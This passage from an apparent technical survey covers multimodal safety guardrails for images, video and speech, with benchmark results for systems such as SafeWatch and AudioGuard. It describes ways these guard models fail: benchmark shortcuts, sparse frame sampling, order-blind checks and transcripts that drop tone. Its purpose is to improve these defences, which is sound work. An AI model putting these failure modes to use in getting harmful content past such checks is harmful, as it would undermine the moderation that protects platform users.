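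The size rule, which uses neither the request nor the content of the picture, was right 82.3% of the time and matched or beat six of the seven commercial models tested. It works because the safe photos came from COCO, a public image collection, and the unsafe ones from a web search, so their sizes differ. On 88 pairs of scenes matched for size, the rule's accuracy fell to 50%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol 71.0%. Those two models were evidently not relying on image size, but a guard trained on MSSBench could learn to rely on it.

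Even with the sizes matched, a check that reads only images could in principle get everything right on MSSBench. The benchmark varies the scene for each request, but each image always has the same label. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on two models' internal activity at the image positions, which carries no information about the request. On images that were not in the training data, the classifiers scored an unsafe image higher than a safe one 88 to 90% of the time.

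Zhang and colleagues then paired each safe and unsafe scene with both the original request and a harmless one, such as a request to describe the picture. This gave 600 groups of four pairs, with exactly one unsafe pair in each group. A classifier that uses only the image or only the text can rank the unsafe pair first in at most half the groups. A classifier that used the internal activity of the model Qwen3-VL-8B after it had read both inputs ranked the unsafe pair first in 95.8% of them.

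Another classifier received the same model's activity from separate runs on the image and the text, and it still scored 93.0%. Because it was linear, it could only add an image score to a text score. Such a rule can solve a table with one unsafe pair, but not one with unsafe pairs on the diagonal. Since it scored so well anyway, even this careful test does not require the full joint reading.

Some errors on MSSBench also come from where the decision threshold is set. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, gave the unsafe scene the higher score in 88.0% of the chat pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. Barrios and Barrios calculate that the best single threshold would raise its accuracy on individual scenes from 69.8% to 79.0%. On simulated household scenes with identical requests, none of the 14 open models they tested ranked unsafe scenes above safe ones much more often than chance,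 so a new threshold would help little there.

### When the text gives the harm away

*VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that several widely used test sets contain images but can be solved from the text alone. One item pairs an image of a gambling scene with a request that mentions an "online gambling site", so a text guard can flag it without the picture.

To measure the leak, they ran Llama Guard 3 Vision on four test sets, first with image and text and then with text alone. On SafeBench, it flagged 54.8% of the pairs when given both, and 54.4% were also flagged from the text alone. The difference was under one percentage point on all four sets. The guard itself may partly explain the small difference, since it labelled every image safe in Zhu and colleagues' image-only tests.

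Their training experiment is more convincing. They used only text examples to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that reads images, to respond safely. Its share of safe answers rose from 50.6% to 96.4% on SafeBench and from 25.3% to 99.6% on VLSafe, about as high as when they trained it on both images and text. From these scores alone, a developer could conclude that safety training doesn't need images.

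Hu and colleagues built VLSBench to close this loophole. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests in neutral words, so that the dangerous information stayed in the image, and collected 2,241 image-text pairs. The table shows the share of safe answers on VLSBench after supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Before training | Text only | Images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
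| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% |

Training with images worked better for both models, but text-only training still produced most of Qwen2-VL-7B's gain. The model may have learned a general caution that carries over to images, or it may simply have begun to warn and refuse more often. VLSBench has no safe pairs, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

VLSBench is also not a pure test of combined risk, because some of its images show drugs or illegal guns, which an image guard with a suitable policy could catch without the text. Hu and colleagues report that two detectors flagged none of the images, but these detectors look for "not safe for work" content and could easily miss a photo of syringes.

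In newer benchmarks, the text alone still gives away many of the answers. When Barrios and Barrios removed the images from HoliSafe, the best of their 14 models still scored an unsafe item above a safe one 91% of the time. Before taking a score as evidence that a model understands text and images together, one should at least check how a text-only guard and an image-only guard score on the same items.

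### Whether a caption is enough

An operator could also caption the image and give the caption and the user's text to an ordinary text guard. The argument from the tables doesn't rule this out, because the guard checks both together. A caption of the rooftop photo next to "I want to fly" may be enough for the guard to detect the risk. Captioning also lets the operator keep a well-tested text guard and gives human reviewers something to read.

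The best evidence for captions comes from *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark includes 57 pairs of requests that share an image and differ by one word, such as asking to stand "behind" or "beyond" a railing at a cliff edge. Three models judged whether each request was safe, and a pair counted as correct only if both verdicts were right.

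| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and image | 43 of 57 | 39 of 57 | 28 of 57 |
| Request and caption | 42 of 57 | 38 of 57 | 24 of 57 |
| Request only | 23 of 57 | 16 of 57 | 10 of 57 |

Captions did almost as well as images here, but the results on 200 VLSBench items are less clear. With captions instead of images, Qwen2-VL-7B's share of safe answers rose from 16.0% to 22.5%, but InternVL2.5-8B's fell from 17.0% to 11.5%. Qwen2-VL-7B's share was highest, at 29.5%, with neither image nor caption, so its gain with captions may come more from removing the image than from adding the description.

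The railing test also favours captions, because the important object is prominent and only the wording changes. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues made another 60 pairs in which the request stays the same and a small part of the image changes. A helmet gets a crack, a food package gets an allergen warning, or a detergent pod appears on a child's saucer. The median edit covers 2.65% of the image. A captioner that isn't given the request can easily omit a crack in a helmet, and the text guard cannot recover the missing detail. Similarly, speech transcripts lose tone of voice, and video summaries can lose the order of events.

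Showing the captioner the request would help it choose what to describe, but it would then have to identify the details that could make the request dangerous. That requires much of the joint analysis of text and image that captioning was meant to avoid.

A model that is given the image may not use the detail either. On the edited images, the three models called 78 unsafe images safe. In 61 of those cases, they correctly answered a direct question about the change, such as whether the traffic light was red. This gives some support to captioning, since a captioning step that included the right questions could have given those facts to a text guard.

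Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced many of these misses to a point inside the models where information should pass from the image to the text that follows it. When they strengthened the attention from that text to the most relevant parts of the image, the models caught 32 of the 59 hazards they had seen but not flagged. The models also judged both images correctly in 93 of 180 pairs, up from 66, so they were not simply flagging more images.

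## How guardrails judge video

A video guard encodes each frame of a clip as it would a single image, joins the resulting blocks of vectors in time order, then adds the policy and the question.

InternVL2, an open model that takes images and video as input, uses 256 tokens for each frame. A one-minute clip at 25 frames per second has 1,500 frames, or 384,000 tokens, so developers give the model only a sample of the frames. Eight frames take 2,048 tokens, and one frame per second takes 15,360.

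### What sampling misses

Eight evenly spaced frames from a 60-second clip are 7.5 seconds apart. If a harmful event lasts two seconds and can start at any point, the chance that a sampled frame falls within it is 2 / 7.5, or about 27%. Catching every two-second event would take at least 30 frames. With eight frames from a 90-minute film, the gaps would be over 11 minutes and the chance about 0.3%. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) names sparse, evenly spaced sampling as one reason models leave harmful content out of their video summaries.

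The simplest video guard runs an image guard on each sampled frame and blocks the clip if any frame scores above the threshold. Sampling more frames catches more short events but also raises more false alarms, as checking a reply at every token does. If each frame of a harmless clip had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the guard would block the clip 7.7% of the time with eight frames and 45% of the time with 60. Errors on similar frames tend to occur together, as they do on neighbouring tokens, so the actual rates would probably be lower.

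### Harm that lies in the order

Even a guard that checks every frame this way ignores the order of the frames. If footage of someone taking a bag from a café table and leaving is played backwards, it shows someone arriving and putting a bag down. Both versions contain the same frames, so the guard can't distinguish them by either the highest score or the average.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Temporal Moderation Gap* that any check that ignores temporal order must give a clip and its shuffled copy the same verdict. If it passes a harmless shuffled copy of a harmful clip, it also passes the original, whatever the threshold.

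They then tested whether people rely on frame order, using 61 AI-generated clips that had passed a frame-by-frame check but that a model reading the frames in order had rated harmful. Each of the 110 participants saw the clips in only one form, mixed with harmless ones.

| What participants saw | Clips that passed the check, blocked | Harmless clips, blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
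| Eight stills | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

The reversed video is the best evidence that order matters, because shuffling changes more than the order: it also makes the movement jerky. The result for eight stills is encouraging for guard developers, since it suggests that a few frames in sequence contain most of the information people need.

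Denser sampling would fix only some of these failures. Of 107 generated clips that got past the eight-frame check, 35 contained an unsafe frame that the sample had missed. The other 72 passed even when the checker scored all 97 frames. Some of those may have passed because the checker was weak. A stronger model flagged 24.1% of 29 such clips when given them one frame at a time.

A model that processes a whole video can still be nearly insensitive to order. X-CLIP, which scores how well a video matches a text, gave almost the same average score to 168 real action clips and to their shuffled copies. Cao and colleagues built their frame checker from public tools, so their figures don't measure any company's actual system.

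### SafeWatch: choosing frames and separating policies

*SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) presents a guard model that reads a video's frames together with a written policy. The model, trained from the eight-billion-parameter InternVL2, writes a description of the video, a true-or-false flag for each of six harm categories, and an explanation. The later OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni were also tested on video, but unlike SafeWatch they handle other media too.

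SafeWatch first uses a small network to divide the video into events, within which any unsafe behaviour should stay much the same. It then uses one frame from each event. The test videos average 61 seconds and 7.4 events, so SafeWatch uses about as many frames as the eight in the earlier example, but chooses them by content. A two-second assault gets its own frame if the network recognises it as a separate event. Using one frame per event preserves the order of events but loses the movement within each.

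A language model normally reads a policy document from start to finish, so a rule's position can affect how much attention it gets. In the original InternVL2, attention to a rule had a correlation of −0.90 with the rule's position, meaning that earlier rules got more attention, and a correlation of only 0.01 with whether the video broke the rule.

SafeWatch encodes each rule separately, so the tokens of one rule cannot attend to those of another. It also gives all the rules equivalent position numbers, so none comes first. The correlation with position shrank to −0.09, and the correlation with the right category rose to 0.73.

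SafeWatch then discards parts of the frames that have little to do with the policy. For each rule and each visual token, it calculates

relevance = this rule's attention to the token / all rules' attention to the token

and keeps the tokens with the highest relevance to each rule. A patch showing a gun should score highly for violence, while a patch of sky should not stand out for any rule. Discarding 90% of the visual tokens cost less than one point of accuracy. Discarding 95% cost about seven points, and discarding 99% cost about 17. The saving in time was small, from 4.2 seconds per video to 3.9.

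Most of SafeWatch's improvement over its base model came from the training data. Fine-tuning InternVL2 on the same data, without separate rules or pruning, raised accuracy from 29.1% to 62.0%. Adding those two techniques and a final stage of training on preferred and rejected explanations raised it to 72.6%.

### What SafeWatch-Bench measures

The data came from SafeWatch-Bench, a collection of two million real and AI-generated clips. Its six categories are sexual content, harassment, violence, misinformation, illegal activities, and hateful or extremist content. Several models proposed and debated labels, a stronger model chose the final ones, and people checked samples from each batch. The labeling models included InternVL2, SafeWatch's own base model. Chen and colleagues used 199,604 videos for training and 1,420 for testing.

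| Test (average accuracy unless stated) | SafeWatch | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Real videos | 72.6% | 43.4% |
| Real videos, F1 | 86.7% | 76.5% |
| AI-generated videos | 72.0% | 44.8% |
| Rules reordered and reworded | 64.7% | 43.1% |
| Labels only, no explanation | 91.4% | 82.2% |
| New rule: child safety | 81.8% | 77.0% |
| New rule: firearms | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| New rule: road accidents | 78.5% | 67.3% |

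SafeWatch's main result is a lead of 29.2 percentage points over GPT-4o on real videos. The lead is only about ten points on F1, and nine when the prompt asks for labels alone. The comparison also favors SafeWatch because GPT-4o is a 2024 model and SafeWatch had trained on videos from the same collection as the test.

SafeWatch's accuracy fell by about eight points when Chen and colleagues reordered and reworded the rules, so it is clearly sensitive to how an operator writes its policy. Because they changed the order and wording together, we can't tell from this result whether order still matters. The three new rules are a better test of whether SafeWatch can follow an unfamiliar policy, and on those it beat GPT-4o by between two and 11 points.

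A large platform may not want to spend four seconds on every upload. *UNIVID* (2026) describes a ByteDance system that first filters for high-risk videos, partly using machine-written captions, and then applies two specialised models. *SafeLens* (2026) also combines fast and slow screening, and criticises SafeWatch for being complex and needing too much training data.

### Steering false alarms and misses

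A video can break several rules at once. A clip of an armed robbery, for example, may count as both violence and illegal activity. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization*, train a guard to output the whole set of labels and to favour either false alarms or misses. They score each answer with the Tversky index:

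TP / (TP + a × FP + b × FN)

TP is the number of correct labels, FP the number of wrongly added labels, and FN the number of missed ones. The weights a and b set the penalties for wrongly added and missed labels. The table shows the scores of two imperfect answers for the robbery.

| Answer | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1.6, b = 0.4 | a = 0.4, b = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Violence, illegal activity, extremism | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

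The first answer misses a label and the second adds a wrong one. The first scores higher if the metric penalizes false alarms more than misses, and the second scores higher if it penalizes misses more.

During reinforcement learning, the guard generates eight answers for each video, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. An all-or-nothing score would give zero to both answers in the table, so training could not favor the better one.

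Fixed weights did not reliably control the guard's behavior. Recall was 73.2% when a miss was weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm, and 77.5% when the weights were reversed. Weighting misses more heavily should have raised recall, not lowered it.

Yang and colleagues therefore adjust the weights during training. The developer sets a target ratio of misses to false alarms, r\*, and the software tracks the actual ratio, r. After each step it computes

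u ← u + η(log r − log r\*), then b = 2 / (1 + e^(−u)) and a = 2 − b

where η is a small step size. If the guard misses too much, r is above r\*, so u and b rise and misses become more costly.

| Target ratio | Achieved ratio | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 66.3% | 86.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 76.2% | 80.7% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 75.7% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 1.40 | 75.7% | 69.1% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 78.6% | 67.6% |

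The ratio moves in the right direction each time, although it is often far from the target. The resulting tradeoff between precision and recall is not always useful. The guard with a target of 0.5 has higher precision and recall than the one with a target of 2, so an operator would have no reason to choose the latter.

Targets for false alarms and misses can also differ by category. Yang and colleagues asked for fewer false alarms on misinformation and fewer misses on extremism. Precision on misinformation rose from 55.3% to 70.4%, and recall on extremism rose from 79.1% to 94.6%. But precision on extremism fell from 80.3% to 31.8%, so about two in three extremism flags were wrong.

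Moving a threshold would be easier than retraining, but it had almost no effect on this balance in the guard trained with fixed, equal weights. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 left recall at 73.6% and changed precision by less than 0.2 points. That guard writes out its reasoning before the labels, and by the time it reaches them, its scores are apparently close to 0 or 1. Each new balance therefore needs its own training run, which took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

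Yang and colleagues measure overall accuracy with the Jaccard index, which is the Tversky index with both weights set to 1. On SafeWatch-Bench's real videos, their best guard built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 75.4%, compared with 70.7% for SafeWatch and 40.7% for the untrained base model. They trained on 11,036 videos and sampled one frame per second. With a newer base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, longer supervised fine-tuning alone reached 74.1%, and the adaptive method added at most 1.4 points. How much the adaptive method improves accuracy therefore depends on the base model.

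### Whether the verdict follows the moment

A model can label a whole clip correctly because of its setting rather than the harmful moment. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) tested six models for this with 925 real clips, mostly dashcam footage of accidents. The models are general-purpose, not guards with a content policy, but their verdicts also need to be based on what happens on screen.

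Each model received five-second windows of 31 frames in order. For each window, it decided whether to issue a warning and rated the risk from none to critical. Three people rated some of the same windows. The onset score compares the risk rating one second before the annotated start of the hazard with the rating half a second after it. A clip scores 1 if the rating rises, 0.5 if it stays the same and 0 if it falls, so a model whose ratings don't respond to the hazard averages about 0.5.

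On the 150 hazard clips that people also rated, the human raters averaged 0.73 and the models averaged 0.56 to 0.68. Claude Opus 5.5 often warned too early. One second before the hazard began, it warned on 57% of clips, compared with 25% for people. Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL often failed to warn even when impact was half a second away, warning on only 19% of clips at that point, while people warned on 84%.

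Vasileva then made "temporal twins" of 207 accident clips. In one version, a video editor erased the road user that caused the accident. In another, it changed only that road user's colour, to control for the effects of editing. If a model warns because of the hazard, its warnings should disappear in the first version and remain in the second.

Two people checked 100 of the erased versions and found that the road user was gone in 81. The table covers those 81, at half a second before impact.

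| Model | Onset score | Fall in warning rate after removal | Clips still drawing a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 76.5 points | 10 of 81 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.67 | 69.1 points | 10 of 81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.60 | 61.7 points | 25 of 81 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 0.59 | 51.9 points | 10 of 81 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.56 | 40.7 points | 31 of 81 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 0.56 | 17.3 points | 8 of 81 |

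All six models clearly responded to the hazard. In the 19 clips where the edit failed, it had no clear effect on any model's warnings, as expected. Some of the remaining warnings were reasonable, since a person who had not seen the originals also warned on six of the 81 clips, usually because the camera car still swerved to avoid a vehicle that was no longer there. Such cases explain few of the warnings from Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3-Flash, which often seem to have reacted to the road scene in general. Nemotron's count was low mostly because it rarely warns on any clip.

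*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on videos of driving, homes, healthcare and industry. Models that caught more hazards also tended to raise more false alarms on safe clips, with a correlation of 0.64.

### Why an anomaly detector is not a guard

Anomaly detectors flag abnormal events such as fights, robberies and explosions, typically in surveillance footage. Early detectors only classified clips as normal or abnormal, while some newer ones also name or explain the event.

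Detecting abnormal events is different from detecting policy violations. A news site may allow footage of a riot that a children's app would block. A video of someone calmly making a false health claim may break a misinformation policy, although nothing unusual happens on screen. XD-Violence, a benchmark widely used for anomaly detection, counts car accidents as violent, but many operators would have no reason to remove dashcam footage of one.

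Chen and colleagues report that the anomaly detector Holmes-VAD averaged 18.1% accuracy on SafeWatch-Bench's real videos. This is weak evidence of the detector's ability, because in their tests it also missed every violent clip in XD-Violence, where it should do well. The way they ran or prompted it may have caused the low scores.

Yang and colleagues found that another detector, VAD-R1, often detected unsafe videos but was less reliable at identifying which rule they broke. With the category definitions in its prompt, it reached an F1 of 81.0% at separating safe videos from unsafe ones, but a Jaccard index of only 47.8% for the categories. Further training on SafeWatch-Bench with VAD-R1's own method left these figures almost unchanged, at 81.1% and 46.4%.

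## How guardrails judge speech and other sound

A guard can judge a voice message by running a speech recogniser and passing the transcript to a text guard, or by giving the recording itself to a model trained on sound. Such a model takes in the waveform, typically as 16,000 measurements per second.

Like an image caption, a transcript lets an operator keep an existing text guard. Its weakness is everything it leaves out.

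### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript of "come here now" is the same whether the speaker is joking or shouting. Transcripts also omit the speaker's age and identity, so a text guard can't tell a child from an adult, or a stranger from a clone of a politician's voice. A scream or a gunshot may produce no text. The speech recogniser can also get words wrong, as in an example from *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) where "mountie" came out as "Amante".

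Some harms depend on voice and words together, like the rooftop photo and "I want to fly". Examples include sexual talk in a child's voice and a false claim in a public figure's voice. In other cases the words are harmless on their own. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a child's voice ask assistants how to drill holes in a wall. The safe response is to mention that the speaker is a child and send them to an adult.

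GPT-4o-Audio answered every request of this kind as if an adult had asked. Qwen3-Omni could tell a child's voice from an adult's in 90.0% of clips when asked directly, yet it took the child into account in only 0.5% of its answers. Both models are assistants, not guards, but a guard built on such a model could also detect a child's voice and ignore it.

Stating the cue in writing often helps. When Wang and colleagues wrote out that the speaker was a child, Gemini 3 Pro's share of appropriate answers rose from 39.5% to 85.0%. An operator could have a separate detector add such notes to the transcript. This would help less with tone, since the share rose only from 16.3% to 32.0% for angry speakers asking about dangerous tools.

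### AudioGuard: two detectors and a list of rules

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) keeps the transcript and adds a second detector for what the transcript leaves out. The two parts can run at the same time.

The first part, SoundGuard, works on the waveform. A network pretrained to recognise speakers turns the clip into a vector, and a small classifier gives each cue its own score between 0 and 1. The cues are the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, a child's voice, and sounds such as gunfire, distress and forced entry.

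The second part, ContentGuard, transcribes the clip with the speech recogniser Whisper and passes the text to TextGuard, a fine-tuned version of Google's small language model Gemma 3. TextGuard uses a classification head to score the transcript as safe or as one of 15 kinds of risk, including fraud, misinformation and self-harm.

A list of rules then joins the scores. Each rule names some cues, some content risks or both, and it fires only if

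sₖ ≥ τₖ for every cue k in the rule, and cₗ ≥ τₗ for every content risk l in the rule

where s is a score from SoundGuard, c is a score from TextGuard, and τ is a threshold. Each rule leads to an action (allow, block or review), and the list sets which rule takes priority.

Suppose a user of a text-to-speech service clones a senator's voice and uses it to announce falsely that the polls have closed early. SoundGuard might give the voice a public-figure score of 0.91, and TextGuard might give the transcript a misinformation score of 0.78. With both thresholds at 0.5, the rule "public figure and misinformation" blocks the clip. If an unknown voice read the same sentence, the public-figure score might be 0.08. That rule would not apply, but a lower-priority rule for misinformation alone could send the clip to a reviewer.

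A voice-cloning service may want to stop anyone from copying the senator's voice, whatever words are in the clip. It can do this without retraining a model by using a rule with only the first score and switching ContentGuard off.

The labels work like the groups in the earlier hairdryer and bath example. Each rule can pair a particular voice with a particular risk, so AudioGuard can handle cases that a single score for sound and another for words could not. But it can't distinguish between cases that get the same labels. TextGuard should mark the child's question about drilling as safe, and it has no label for power tools, so no rule can single that question out. SoundGuard also has no label for whether a voice is real or cloned, so the senator rule would block a genuine recording of the senator making the same false claim.

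### AudioSafetyBench

To test the system, Kang and colleagues built AudioSafetyBench. They collected the published policies of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom, Discord and Twitch, and used a language model to help turn them into a taxonomy. Language models then wrote things people might say on such platforms, and synthetic voices read them out. Some voices were clones of public figures' voices, and some sounded like children. Screams, explosions and similar sounds came from public recordings and sound-effect libraries.

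The benchmark has 13,535 English clips and more than 50 voices. Kang and colleagues also translated 1,350 examples into each of 16 other languages with Google Translate and had the same voices read them. The English speech set contains 4,275 unsafe clips and as many "hard benign" ones, which are harmless but include alarming words or sounds, such as a siren in a film.

An unsafe clip stayed in the benchmark only if ordinary transcript moderation had failed to flag it and three annotators agreed on the label. This makes the test demanding, but it also means the benchmark can't be used to measure how often transcript moderation misses harm in normal traffic.

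The table shows accuracy on the benchmark's three parts, the last of which imitates misuse of the voice generator ElevenLabs. A system gets credit for a clip only if it judges both the sound and the content correctly. The average also covers four outside test sets.

| System | Speech | Other sounds | ElevenLabs clips | Average, seven sets | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 83.2% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 87.1% | 1.42 |
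| Gemini 3 | 35.7% | 74.9% | 73.2% | 74.0% | 3.25 |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9% | 72.0% | 40.0% | 67.2% | 2.54 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.5% | 60.7% | 36.2% | 57.5% | 1.83 |
| Gemma 3n | 19.4% | 37.9% | 42.7% | 52.4% | 0.82 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.5% | 59.7% | 10.3% | 49.9% | 1.04 |

AudioGuard's large lead over Gemini 3 on speech comes from naming the speaker. On content alone, Gemini 3 was right 93.4% of the time and AudioGuard 93.6%. The other models had to give a celebrity's name in a fixed format, whereas SoundGuard chose from a list of names it had trained on. Some commercial models may also decline to identify people. GPT-4o-Audio refused 44.7% of the requests in *VoxSafeBench* to infer personal traits from a voice, and a refusal would count as an error in AudioGuard's test. The lead matters much more to a service that must stop users imitating public figures than to one that screens voice chat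 for abuse.

Some of the scores are also inconsistent. The overall score requires both parts to be right, so it can't be higher than the score for either part. Yet AudioGuard scores 89.0% overall on the ElevenLabs clips and 79.0% on their sound alone. On speech, the overall and sound-only scores are identical for all six systems. That would mean every system judged the words correctly whenever it named the speaker correctly, which is hard to believe of Audio Flamingo 3, whose content accuracy was 52.3%. The speech column may measure only speaker naming.

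The times aren't directly comparable either. Kang and colleagues ran AudioGuard on their own graphics processor but reached Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio over the internet, so the times for those two models include network delays. Two of the open models were faster than AudioGuard.

### Thresholds, noise and other languages

AudioGuard's accuracy depends heavily on its thresholds. Its average accuracy across the benchmark's three parts was 86.6% with every threshold at 0.5, and above 80% at 0.3 and 0.7. It fell to 35.8% at 0.1 and 40.4% at 0.9.

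Transcription errors are another weak point. To reduce their effect, Kang and colleagues had a synthetic voice read the training text aloud and a recogniser transcribe it, so that TextGuard learned from text with typical mistakes. This raised content accuracy on speech from 90.2% to 93.6%. A stronger sound encoder, WavLM-Large, improved overall accuracy on speech by about two points but lowered it on the other two parts. Background noise lowered AudioGuard's score on speech by 3.9 points and Gemini 3's by only 0.2, although AudioGuard stayed far ahead.

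TextGuard trained only on English but improved in all 17 languages. Its F1 rose from 65.7% to 86.2% in English and by 13 to 17 points in each of the others. Kang and colleagues suggest that good labels in one language may therefore improve results in many others.

The resulting F1 scores are still low, ranging from 56.2% in Hindi to 69.2% in French. If half of the translated items are unsafe, as in the English speech set, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7%. TextGuard beats that in only three of the 16 other languages. Training in English does transfer to other languages, but these results don't show that TextGuard is ready for use in Hindi or Japanese.

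### Benchmarks read aloud, and MuTox

An easy way to make an audio benchmark is to have a synthetic voice read a text benchmark aloud. The labels still come from the text, so the voice doesn't affect the right answer. With perfect transcription, a text guard would score the same as on the original benchmark. Such a test mostly measures how well a system transcribes speech and judges the words, and a guard can do well on it while ignoring tone, the speaker's age and background sounds.

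Training data made this way can teach a guard to ignore the voice. *Protect*, a guard for business systems, was trained on text samples read by varied synthetic voices. *Protect* (2025) presents this variety as a way to make the guard focus on meaning without being biased by how people sound. This is useful for handling different accents, but it doesn't train the guard to recognize a child's voice.

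Tests that use synthetic speech can give similar results to tests that use human recordings. When three adults recorded the scripts for several of the *VoxSafeBench* tasks, average scores on the safety and privacy tasks changed by at most 3.2 points. Whether the voice can change the correct label matters more than whether the speech is synthetic.

MuTox uses real recorded speech. *Seamless* (2023), a paper on Meta's speech translation work, says the aim was to train and test detectors without relying only on text, since tone and emotion can also make speech toxic. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) describes 20,000 clips each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. Annotators marked whether each clip was toxic and whether the cause was particular words, a raised voice, an aggressive tone or a threat, including veiled threats such as "it would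 be a shame if something happened to your family".

Costa-jussà and colleagues then compared the two routes by training a small classifier that could take a vector from either the speech or its transcript. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a toxic clip scores higher than a harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Test clips | From the speech | From the transcript |
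|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Dutch | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Average, 30 languages | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The averages are almost equal, though the transcript has a clear advantage in English and Spanish. This doesn't prove that tone adds little, because Costa-jussà and colleagues used text classifiers to choose which clips to annotate, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the set towards toxic words. A clip with polite words and a menacing tone was less likely to be included.

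MuTox is still much harder than a text benchmark read aloud. The larger OmniGuard model from Zhu and colleagues has an F1 of 87.8% on a spoken version of WildGuardMix but 43.7% on MuTox. Part of that gap comes from the smaller share of harmful clips in MuTox.

### The case for a single model

AudioGuard needs a recogniser, a language model, a sound classifier and a set of thresholds, and updating any of the models could make the thresholds wrong. A single model has fewer parts to maintain and can also use the words to interpret a sound. Gunfire probably comes from a game if someone is saying "we're nearly at the next level", but probably not if they're saying "he's in the building". SoundGuard would give both clips the same label, so if TextGuard marks both sentences safe, no rule based on those labels can tell the clips apart.

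*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security risks in audio agents, describes SALMONN-Guard, which examines speech, other sounds and text together to find such combined harms. *Omni-UBench* (2026) reports that large enough general models show strong potential as moderators even without being trained as guards, which would make using a single model easier still.

Kang and colleagues object that training a single model requires audio labelled for both sound and content, which is expensive, and that one model adapts poorly to services with different needs. Their experiments don't test this properly, because they never trained a single model on their own clips. They only prompted the rival models, asking for the speaker and a content category without mentioning gunfire or screams.

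A model that receives the waveform may also make little use of it. Billa compared speech models with pipelines that transcribed the audio and passed the transcript to the same underlying language model. When the speech model Ultravox and its matching pipeline both misjudged the topic of a news story, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. The three open speech models scored between 30% and 44% on recognising emotion in television dialogue, while the strongest transcript pipeline scored 52%. Gemini 2.0 Flash did benefit somewhat from sound, scoring 68% on sarcasm against the pipeline's 60%. These are older, general models, so a newer one trained as a guard might do better.

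The game platform Roblox already uses a single model to classify live voice chat directly from the waveform. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) explains that a verdict depends on volume and tone as well as words. Skipping transcription also saves computation, because a speech recogniser has to generate text one token at a time. Roblox's internal system has 320 million parameters and handles 10,000 requests per second at peak, according to *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026).

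Even so, an earlier version learned from labels based on transcripts. *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (Liu, Nandwana and colleagues, 2024) describes how a speech recogniser transcribed the training clips and a text classifier labelled them from the transcripts. A clip that was abusive only in tone would normally have been labelled harmless. Roblox trained the version it released in 2026 on 250,000 hours of machine-labelled speech and 29,000 hours labelled by people.

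That version catches 61% of abuse at a 1% false-positive rate, with each language weighted by its use on the platform. Recall ranges from 29.5% in Czech to 75.2% in Polish. In English, recall is 67.9% and precision 68.5%, which implies that only about 3% of the test phrases were abusive. The results are therefore a better guide to live use than those from a test set that is half harmful. Roblox left the "disruptive audio" category out of the evaluation, so the results are little help in judging how the model handles sounds other than speech.

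## Labels for category, severity and action, and rules that can change

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a passport and asks how to change the name in it, and the assistant declines to help. The label "unsafe" doesn't show which rule the request breaks, how badly it breaks it, or that only the request raises a concern, since the photo and the answer are harmless. The label also doesn't specify what the software should do next. It should give a forger no help, but someone who has just married needs to know which form to fill in.

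The category matters because operators handle different harms differently. A platform may have to report an image of child abuse to the authorities, show a helpline number to a user who mentions suicide, and simply take down a pirated textbook. Newer taxonomies have several layers, so an operator can set one response for a whole branch and a stricter one for a single item in it. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides harm into 15 categories and 55 subcategories. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) uses eight top-level categories, one of them for harmless content, with 27 below them and more than 80 specific risks at the bottom.

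Guards often detect harm but put it in the wrong category. The guard that Wang and colleagues trained chose the right category out of 15 for 76.7% of 3,900 test items, compared with 73.3% for the general model GPT-5.4. It correctly categorised 88% of the items about risky financial practices but only 53% of those about false beliefs. It most often mislabelled the rest of the false-belief items as unfair or toxic content.

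### Five levels from judges that disagree

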